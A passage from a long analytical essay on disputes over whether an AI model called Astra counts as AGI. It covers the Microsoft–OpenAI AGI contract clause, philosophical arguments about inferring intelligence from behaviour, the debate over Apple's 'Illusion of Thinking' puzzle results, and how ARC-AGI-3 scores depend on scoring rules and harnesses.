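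LeCun disagrees with Amodei more deeply. He said that language models have succeeded "because language is easy" and that they can pass the bar exam but can't deal with the physical world, which is why we have no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere. He thinks a system needs a world model, an internal way to predict the results of its actions, and he hopes to build one by training on video. Kahn groups him with Hassabis because both deny that language models are the path to human-level intelligence. But Hassabis wants an addition or two to current methods, while LeCun wants a completely different approach.

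This disagreement could also turn into a dispute about words later. LeCun said he couldn't imagine building agents that can't predict consequences. Astra, which OpenAI credits to large-scale text training and reinforcement learning, now works on a computer for hours at a time. An admirer of language models could take this as a refutation. LeCun could answer that Astra must then have acquired some kind of world model, or that operating a computer isn't dealing with the physical world. To avoid arguing over what "world model" means, the two sides could ban that phrase too, and each say whether they expect a system trained mainly on text to be able to run a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen.

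### The AGI clause

Chalmers points out that a dispute about a word can have serious consequences when a law or a contract contains that word. For several years, a contract worth billions of dollars contained "AGI". Yet people who call a dispute "merely verbal" seem to be declaring it over, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*.

In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The contract became public as an exhibit in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Its definition of AGI was almost word for word the one in OpenAI's charter, according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just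 revealed*. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early (Fortune, 2025).

A later agreement added a profit test to the definition. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, which said that under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this test as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have had to meet both. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

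Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it measures something else. A company could earn $100 billion from a very narrow product, and a machine as capable as any human would earn nothing if its makers gave it away.

According to people whom OODA Loop describes as familiar with the matter, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed during OpenAI's renegotiation with Microsoft that they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Each view suited its holder's company. That doesn't make either view wrong, but it is a reason to want a judge from outside both companies.

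In October 2025 the companies agreed on exactly that. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. A good deal depended on the panel:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
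- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI.

Microsoft and OpenAI replaced these terms six months later. Under the deal that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder says directly that it has been removed.

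Greg Brockman welcomed the world to "the AGI era" less than five months after the term had stopped affecting what OpenAI owed Microsoft. If he had formally declared AGI in March, the question would have gone to the panel, and if the panel had agreed, the revenue-sharing agreement would have ended. But the Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on a stock-market listing or on AGI.

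### Arguing over how to use a word

People also argue over the word "AGI" when they have no contract at stake, because it carries prestige and alarm. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that whoever sets the definition also determines when people can say AGI has arrived, which affects company valuations, regulation and public research priorities.

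In 2013, the philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell called arguments of this sort "metalinguistic negotiation". In their account, two people can use a word in different senses, each speak truly in their own sense, and still have a real disagreement, because each is arguing for a view about how everyone should use it. One of their examples is an argument about whether the racehorse Secretariat was a great athlete. Sports fans can agree about every race he ran and still disagree about whether to honour a horse alongside people.

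Some of the argument over Astra fits this description. When Gary Marcus accused Huang of a corporate takeover of a scientific question, he was objecting to Huang's attempt to settle how everyone uses the word, so a new benchmark result wouldn't resolve his objection.

Chalmers would have both men ask what they need the word for. A government worried about unemployment needs a term for systems that can do most paid work, and needn't care how much text they learned from. A scientist who studies learning may care mainly about that. They could avoid the dispute by using two terms, though perhaps neither would want to give up the famous one.

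In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie described some terms from politics, art and morality, such as "democracy", as essentially contested concepts. Competent speakers keep disputing them because using the word also passes judgement on what it describes. Aguilera Briones applies the idea to AGI. Like Gallie's examples, AGI is a concept that expresses approval, has many parts, and changes as new cases come up. It is less clear whether it meets all of his conditions, and Aguilera Briones leaves the question open. One condition is that the rivals recognise a shared example of the concept. Human beings are the natural candidate, but Yann LeCun and his co-authors deny that human intelligence is general at all.

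Aguilera Briones concludes that better evidence about what AI can do won't end the disagreement by itself. That seems right, but disputes over words do sometimes end. Chalmers quotes the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, who insists that a whale is a fish while listing its lungs and warm blood. The narrator already had the relevant facts, but hardly anyone agrees with him today because biologists' use of "fish" proved more convenient. One of the definitions of AGI could become standard for the same reason.

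### The goalposts

Believers in AGI often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. According to Musser, the field redrew the boundary between machines and people after every advance, from chess to Go to chatbots, to keep the two apart. If Astra's critics are doing the same, we can learn little about Astra from their verdicts, since no result would change them.

The charge of moving the goalposts applies only to a person who held the earlier standard. The field has included people who expected a champion chess program to be intelligent and people who never did, and a new critic with a new standard hasn't abandoned an old one.

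A person who did hold the old standard may have dropped it for a bad reason, that a machine met it. Or the standard may have been a poor proxy. People expected anything that met it to have some wider ability, and then a machine met it without that ability. Either way, the change comes just after a machine succeeds, so the timing doesn't show which reason applies.

A better test is to list what else people expected of a machine that met the standard, then check whether the machine that met it can do those things. People who drop the standard have good reason to if the machine can't do them, and are moving the goalposts if it can.

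Chess is a clear example of a poor proxy for general intelligence. Chess programs could only play chess, even though people could reasonably expect a machine that played as well as strong human players to have some of their other abilities, such as reading, planning a holiday and learning a new game.

Conversation is a harder case. People expected a machine that could talk like a person to be able to do a wide range of other things, and language models can. Someone who treated conversation as the test and now gives it no weight is changing the standard. It is more reasonable to object that a human would also remember the conversation next week, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues.

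Whether the standard for AGI has risen since the term appeared depends on which early use you pick. Musser writes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or consciousness. But Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, as quoted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, required systems usable in "essentially any phase" of industrial or military operations that needs human intelligence. The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter covers only "most" economically valuable work. A critic who objects that Astra can't yet do most jobs is therefore applying a lower standard than Gubrud's.

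People can also lower the standard for AGI. OpenAI's published definition is still the one in its charter, and the public evidence doesn't show that Astra meets it. Brockman's explanation is that AGI hasn't arrived in the single recognisable moment OpenAI once expected. That could be a good reason to abandon a sharp threshold, but to justify a lower one, he would need to show that Astra already does what people expected only from a machine that met the charter's definition, such as taking over most kinds of paid work.

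The test works best when people write down their expectations beforehand, because afterwards anyone can claim to have expected more. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard when it withheld the label from Astra. Marcus and Miles Brundage also recorded their expectations in advance, with their ten tasks. If AI completes eight of them by the end of 2027 and Marcus then says that the tasks were badly chosen, he will have to name something that success should have brought and didn't.

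## What good performance is taken to prove

Two people can agree on a definition of AGI and on everything Astra has done, and still disagree about whether Astra meets the definition. They may disagree about whether one success proves an ability, whether it matters how a model arrives at its answers, whether a failure shows that an ability is missing or only that the test was bad, and who has to prove their case. People rarely state their standards for judging the evidence, so each side can easily think the other is ignoring it.

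### Judging models as we judge people

The best-known academic case that AGI is already here appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Their argument has four steps:

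1. Humans have general intelligence.
2. We know this about other people from what they say and do. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that she understands.
3. It would be unfair to demand more of a machine than of a person.
4. Today's models do what we ask of people, and often more, in many different fields.

Some observers conclude from good performance that language models, like people, have general intelligence. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain what you have observed. If a new colleague can repair your code and talk sensibly about French politics, her intelligence explains this better than luck does.

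Erika Johnson, who described the essay for the University of California, writes that it sorts the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the expert tier, and that the superhuman tier shouldn't be required, because hardly any human reaches it. In March 2025, another team at the university found that judges who conversed with both GPT-4.5 and a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

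Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Models invent facts | People have false memories and biases too, and often state them confidently |
| Models need vastly more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to get there plays as well as one who took a year |
| Models have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if it only ever spoke to us by radio, and Stephen Hawking's physical limitations took nothing from his intelligence |
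| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that answered every question accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent |
| Models have no inner picture of the world | Having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if things were different |

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, several people thought the essay's answers were too hasty. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking had a body and set his own goals. Conner argued that the serious reason for requiring a body is that general intelligence may depend on getting feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. That objection was stronger in February than it is against an agent such as Astra, though a user still sets Astra's task. Daniel Story complained that the definition shifts. If AGI means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that humans do, and some of those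 involve moving about, then Chen and colleagues can't dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. They would have to say that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task.

Elisa Freschi objected that a baby learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text a model needs, which suggests to her that the baby recognises patterns while the model just accumulates data. The chess-master answer meets this objection under the essay's definition, which is about what a system can do, but not under ARC Prize's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning.

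### Behaviour alone, or the process behind it

The sharpest replies dispute the inference from what models do to what they are. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two comparable black boxes. Scientists don't fully understand how the mind works, and we have no explanation other than intelligence for what people do. But engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci thinks this already explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to attribute intelligence to them. On this view, establishing AGI would require finding behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

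A rival explanation for a model's good performance does weaken the inference that the model is intelligent. A student's perfect exam is much weaker evidence of her ability if she had the answer key, and a model trained on much of the internet has seen many answer keys. But "it predicts the next token" is a poor rival explanation because it fits every output equally well, so it can't help anyone predict whether the next model will prove a theorem or get it wrong. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, says that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

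Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle, but it's hard to see how any machine could pass his test. Everything a machine does follows from its mechanism, as everything a person does presumably follows from the brain's. If neuroscientists fully worked out the brain's mechanism, then by the same test people's behaviour would no longer be evidence of their intelligence. Vannacci could answer that people don't need to pass, because we got the concept of intelligence from them. That may be so, but it doesn't tell us how to recognise intelligence in anything else.

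The philosopher Tim Maudlin has a better version of the objection, which he posted on Daily Nous and which also appears under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*. He agrees that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, but says that we also use our knowledge that they are people. A shopper can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree. If she knew that somebody had spent years making convincing imitations, she would be right to look more closely. On this view, anyone who takes all the evidence into account should ask more of a machine, and doing so isn't bias.

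Maudlin also uses an old thought experiment, a table that lists a good reply to every possible typed message. It would pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. Defenders of behavioural tests answer that the table would be bigger than the visible universe. Maudlin calls this irrelevant, and he is right if we are defining intelligence, because the table shows that giving good answers is not the same as being intelligent. But size matters when we are explaining a real system. Astra runs in a data centre, which could not hold the table, so something else must explain its behaviour. Maudlin adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

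Maudlin wants a machine to produce its answers in a way "appropriately similar" to ours, which leaves open how similar. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* uses the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing a system: the problem it solves, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. A machine can resemble people at one level but not the others. Chen and colleagues' argument depends on resemblance only in the problems solved, while Maudlin's standard also covers the steps.

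In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give evidence that people and language models reach their judgments by different steps. They describe a study in which both rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models still gave confident ratings.

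The study does show a difference in process, which its organisers found in the models' behaviour on harder cases, without examining their internals. If a hidden difference is important, it should eventually affect what a system does in some situation, and the main reason to study process is to help predict behaviour in situations nobody has tested. People who care about consciousness or moral status have further reasons to study process, but none of the six definitions of AGI in this dispute mentions either.

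People can also be wrong about which process a task requires. Some researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks need feedback mechanisms, but Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that these tasks might not need them.

Another objection, from Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), is that companies build these systems to produce the signs of thought, so we can't use those signs as evidence of thought. This seriously weakens the Turing test as evidence, since a model trained on human writing will naturally sound human. It weakens evidence from tasks with checkable results much less. Salvaggio concedes that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from a machine that codes.

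### One success or reliable success

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the internal knowledge that underlies an ability, from performance, which is what a system observably does. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965, and Milliere and Rathkopf (2026) apply it to language models. A tired speaker can garble a sentence and still know the grammar of her language, while a tourist who reads a perfect sentence from a phrasebook may not know any.

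How much one success proves therefore depends on how likely it would be without the relevant competence. Someone who guesses on a four-option question will be right a quarter of the time. But nobody proves a new theorem by guessing, so Astra's part in the prime gaps result was enough to show that it could contribute to research, however many attempts had failed along the way.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject this standard for general intelligence. They say AGI originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, whereas current models are sensitive to how people phrase a request, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They wrote this before Astra, but the two standards still lead to different conclusions about it. People who ask whether Astra can do a day's work will say yes, based on its 12 hours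 at a 50% success rate, while those who ask whether a company could leave it to do that work will say no, because it reaches only 70 minutes at 80%.

I would expect the choice between these standards to depend on how cheaply people can check the work.

A mathematician with proof-checking software can discard 99 bad proofs and keep the good one, but a company that lets an agent pay its invoices may not notice the bad payments until the money is gone.

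Success in one area is also weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has promoted this idea for some time, according to the blog post *Performance and Competence*. Someone who can explain tax law can almost certainly read a bus timetable, because people's abilities tend to occur together. Astra solves nearly all the hardest FrontierMath problems but still fails many everyday computer tasks.

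Chen and colleagues argue that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we already have for models. We do, but we know a lot about people before we talk to them, whereas with a machine we need separate evidence for each area. Chen and colleagues do survey many areas, so their conclusion may still hold, but the comparison with people doesn't justify testing models in fewer areas.

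Passing a test in an area may not prove competence in it. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), small changes to a task can cause models to make mistakes, and what models write about a situation is sometimes inconsistent with what they do when they act as agents.

### When a failure counts

A commenter on Leiter Reports cited a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who asked current models to draw a possum and label a given number of its body parts. They drew good possums, but the labels pointed more or less at random, with "ear" on a foot. The commenter thought this showed what a system lacks when it knows the world only through text, since any child can do the task. Another commenter, no great defender of language models, blamed the way companies had trained the vision components separately and attached them afterwards. He expected models to pass the test within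 one to three years. The two agreed about the drawings but disagreed about whether they were evidence of the models' competence or of their performance.

Machines sometimes fail in strange ways that people don't. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that researchers can tell whether such failures reflect a deep difference in ability or something superficial only if the comparison is fair to both sides. A machine may fail because the test prevents it from showing an ability it has. Firestone says that before concluding the machine lacks the ability, researchers should put people under the same restriction or lift it for the machine. Astra's higher score on ARC-AGI-3 raises this issue because the harness let it keep its reasoning, as human players do anyway.

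A fair comparison also requires an accurate view of what people can do. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation". For example, critics may hold a model's invented citation against it and forget how often people misremember things.

A fair comparison can also make the machine look worse. A third commenter on Leiter Reports argued that a person with a model's memory, data and computing power would do at least as well, and that models should be compared with a human who uses the same energy and space. Doing otherwise, he said, is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing it with a bird, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

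### The puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025 these disagreements all came up in an argument over one experiment. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, all at Apple, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, because the questions may have been in the training data. So they used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time:

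- **Tower of Hanoi.** Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
- **Checker Jumping.** Swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing.** Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving any actor with somebody else's agent unless their own is there too.
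- **Blocks World.** Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 attempts from each model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. As the puzzles grew, accuracy declined, then collapsed to nearly zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with five disks and almost none with eight. It failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 moves. Two results looked especially bad for the models. They wrote out less reasoning as they approached the collapse, although they had plenty of room left to write more, and they did no better when the prompt included the solution method.

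In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Gary Marcus argued that the result made it very unlikely that models like these would reach AGI. He admitted that his argument was weakened by the fact that many ordinary people also make mistakes with eight disks, but answered that we invented computers to do such things reliably.

The most widely shared reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Claude Opus did most of the writing, and Lawsen later said that he had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes, according to The Decoder. Its three main points are still worth answering.

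The first objection concerned output limits. At about ten tokens a move, a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens runs out at 12 or 13 disks in the Tower of Hanoi. But accuracy collapsed at about eight disks, where the full answer takes roughly 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were cutting their answers short on purpose. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came about 100 moves into a solution of about 1,000. A model that stops to save space leaves a short list of correct moves, so an early wrong move needs a different explanation.

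Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing these unsolvable cases. In a revised version of their paper, they limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs and pointed out that the models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs.

Lawsen's last point was that models could solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks if he asked for a program that prints the moves. Accuracy was very high, though he had run only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the program is probably in the training data and that they wanted to test reasoning. They compared asking for the program to letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. The two sides disagree about which ability was being tested. Writing the program shows that a model knows the method, while listing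 a thousand moves correctly shows that it can carry the method out. A person who could explain the method but went wrong on move 100 would still understand the puzzle.

The collapse is also less revealing than it looks. If a model has the same chance of getting each move right however big the puzzle is, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is that probability raised to the power of the number of moves, which falls exponentially as puzzles get longer.

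| Disks | Moves | Puzzles solved at 99% accuracy per move | Puzzles solved at 99.9% accuracy per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically none | 2% |

A steep drop in performance doesn't prove that a model has stopped reasoning. The blog post *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticises Apple's team more broadly for passing over mundane explanations in favour of a grand one.

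A constant error rate per move doesn't explain all the data, however. Claude needed an accuracy of about 99.9% per move to solve nearly every five-disk puzzle, and at that rate it should have solved about three-quarters of the eight-disk ones. It also made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12. The models seem to have got worse at single moves as the puzzles grew, which is a real weakness.

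Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated the two most disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request where the last one had ended, which avoided long answers. Gemini still struggled with about eight or more disks. When two copies took turns, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

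On River Crossing, by contrast, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four when they used only solvable versions of the puzzle. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had used when earlier models failed with three pairs. In this case, the failure that Shojaee and colleagues had attributed to reasoning models in general was specific to the models they tested.

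Later models still show the collapse. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on easy versions, then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, and improvement on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others. Utsho and colleagues take abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching because they assume genuine reasoning would get worse gradually. But they also give the formula used for the table above, and that formula produces an abrupt drop even when the error rate is constant.

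All six models are older than Astra, whose results on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with a general inability to plan. But in those games the player sees the new position after every move, while a model listing the moves for Tower of Hanoi has to keep track of the disks itself. Astra's success on the games therefore doesn't show that it could write out a thousand moves without a mistake.

### Who has to prove their case

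When the evidence is mixed, two people can agree on how likely it is that a model is AGI and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, because they place the burden of proof differently. Suppose both think there is a 60% chance that Astra meets some agreed definition of AGI. One thinks nobody should announce AGI without being 95% sure, so she says Astra isn't AGI. The other thinks a machine with results like Astra's should be called AGI unless somebody is 95% sure it falls short, so he says it is.

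Chen and colleagues argue that if a model does what we accept as proof of intelligence in people, anyone who still denies its intelligence has to say what is missing and why we don't ask it of people. Vannacci thinks the mechanism already explains everything, so he puts the burden of proof on those who claim the model is intelligent. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize and Marcus also put the burden on that side in the case of Astra.

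Neither rule about who must supply the proof suits every purpose, because wrongly declaring AGI does different damage from wrongly denying it. Under Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, a mistaken declaration of AGI would have ended payments that OpenAI owed, so it made sense to require proof from OpenAI. A government that waits for proof of AGI before preparing will probably prepare too late, so it has reason to put the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to prepare for.

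People who credit language models with general intelligence also have to say which system they mean. One commenter on Leiter Reports argued that Chen and colleagues never show that "an LLM" is a single thing. It might be one version of a model, one conversation, or all the computation a company runs, and the commenter thought marketing had set the boundaries. This objection matters less if intelligence is defined by performance on tasks, because a test score belongs to whatever system took the test. But later claims have to be about that same system, which is why the AGI Society objected to crediting Astra with a proof that a different OpenAI model had found.

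Toby Walsh predicted that Astra will fail at things an eight-year-old can do. Critics can hold him to that prediction, so he took on a burden of proof that he could have left to OpenAI. Chen and colleagues did not say what result would change their minds, and the only one Vannacci named was behaviour that goes beyond a machine's own mechanism.

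## What a benchmark score measures

On the day Astra was released, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both are genuine, and neither means that Astra is that percentage of the way to general intelligence. A benchmark score depends on the model, but also on the tasks the organisers set, how they mark them, the people they compare the model with, and the software they put around it. Observers who quote the same score can disagree about how much of it to credit to the model.

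### The games

Players of an ARC-AGI-3 game get no instructions. They see a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, and they can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The game is turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and the later ones combine the rules players have already learned.

ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some act with a purpose. They also let programs press buttons at random, and wanted such a program to solve no level beyond the tutorials more than once in 10,000 tries.

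Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it has to send to the companies' servers, and keeps the last 55 for its own competition. Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% are both scores on the semi-private games.

### From moves to a percentage

ARC Prize scores a model by how many moves it needs. For each level that the model completes, the score is

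level score = (human baseline ÷ model's moves)²

A model that matches the baseline gets 100% for the level, and one that needs twice as many moves gets 25%. Only moves in the game count, so longer reasoning doesn't lower the score. In official tests, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of moves, when the level would be worth only 4%. A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, which can make up for using slightly more moves than the baseline on another level of the same game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives later levels more weight, with a weight of one for level 1, two for level 2, and so on. The final score is the average over all games.

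Here is an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | Model's moves | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | Not completed | 0% | 5 |

The model completed four of the five levels but scored only 32% on the game. If ARC Prize didn't square the ratio, the score would be 43%. ARC Prize squares it to create a wide gap between the scores of models that play nearly as well as people and those of models that blunder through.

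A model could therefore score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in some games and making no progress in others. Astra's result is probably closer to the second. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games, but found this true only of brute-force methods. Once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

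### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize brought members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco, where each played about nine unfamiliar games in 90 minutes. (It has put their number at 486, 458 and about 500 in different documents.) About ten people tried each game. The baseline for a level is the median result among those who completed it, or the slower of the two middle results if an even number did.

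The baseline therefore leaves out people who got stuck, and many did. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 12 who tried another did. The baseline for the last level of that second game is the slower of those two people. ARC Prize used a stricter baseline, the second-best player, until it noticed that one lucky early choice could decide a level.

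Some conditions make the baseline easier to beat. Testers got $5 for every game they solved but no bonus for solving it in few moves, and they had no scratch pad.

When it launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, ARC Prize (2026) wrote: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure is the share of games that people can solve, and the AI figure is an efficiency score. The human figure is 100% because ARC Prize tried out 414 candidate games and revised or dropped any that fewer than two people solved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published logs that the average tester would get 48% under the efficiency rule.

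If that estimate held for the semi-private games, Astra would be ahead of the average tester despite its lower score. But OpenAI's estimate is for the public games, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. Its technical report describes the private games as much harder for both people and AI, while its testing policy describes the public ones as harder.

### The two harnesses

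ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem privately before it answers. It ran all six once with its own standard harness and once with what it calls a provider adapter, which uses features that OpenAI built for its models.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
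|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

A language model keeps no memory between requests. Before every move, the harness sends the model a text with the current screen and some record of the game so far, and this text is its only input. The contents of that record matter a great deal in a game whose rules the player has to discover.

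OpenAI explained the problem with the standard harness in July, while investigating why GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 squares, so the record can hold about 40 screens at one character per square.

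The provider adapter changes both. It sends the model's private reasoning back with the next request, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, called compaction. In the games that Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster, presumably because the model no longer had to start from scratch.

In the bottom row of the table, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% even with reasoning set to none, when there should be little private reasoning to hand back. Much of that gap probably comes from how the adapter handles long histories. ARC Prize published no runs with only one of the two features switched on, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

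The Next Web went too far in concluding that the score "came from a harness, not the model". With the same two features, Sol reached 38.3% on the public games. The software lets a model use what it has learned about a game, but the model still has to learn it, and Astra is evidently much better than Sol at learning the games.

In the standard column, Astra also did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, which ARC Prize doesn't explain. The difference may be noise. ARC Prize runs each setting only once, which is understandable at $17,000 to $50,000 a run, and gives no margins of error. If Astra tends either to master a game or to get nowhere, a sample of 55 games leaves a margin of roughly 13 points either side of 62.7%. The gap between the two harnesses is far larger than that, but the gap between maximum and high effort is not.

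### ARC Prize's case and OpenAI's case

In the spring, ARC Prize planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard. It wanted to test models as it had tested people, without preparation, and argued that a future AGI won't need people to set up each new task for it. Researchers had built harnesses around a few of the public games, and ARC Prize tried them on others. With a harness from Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0.0% on another game with or without the harness. So part of the 97.1% came from the work of the people who wrote the harness.

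OpenAI's two settings are different because they weren't designed for these games. Any developer can switch them on, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming agent. OpenAI argued that it trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that deletes this reasoning tests them under conditions users rarely encounter. In leaderboard runs of one public game, no leading model had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six levels with the settings on.

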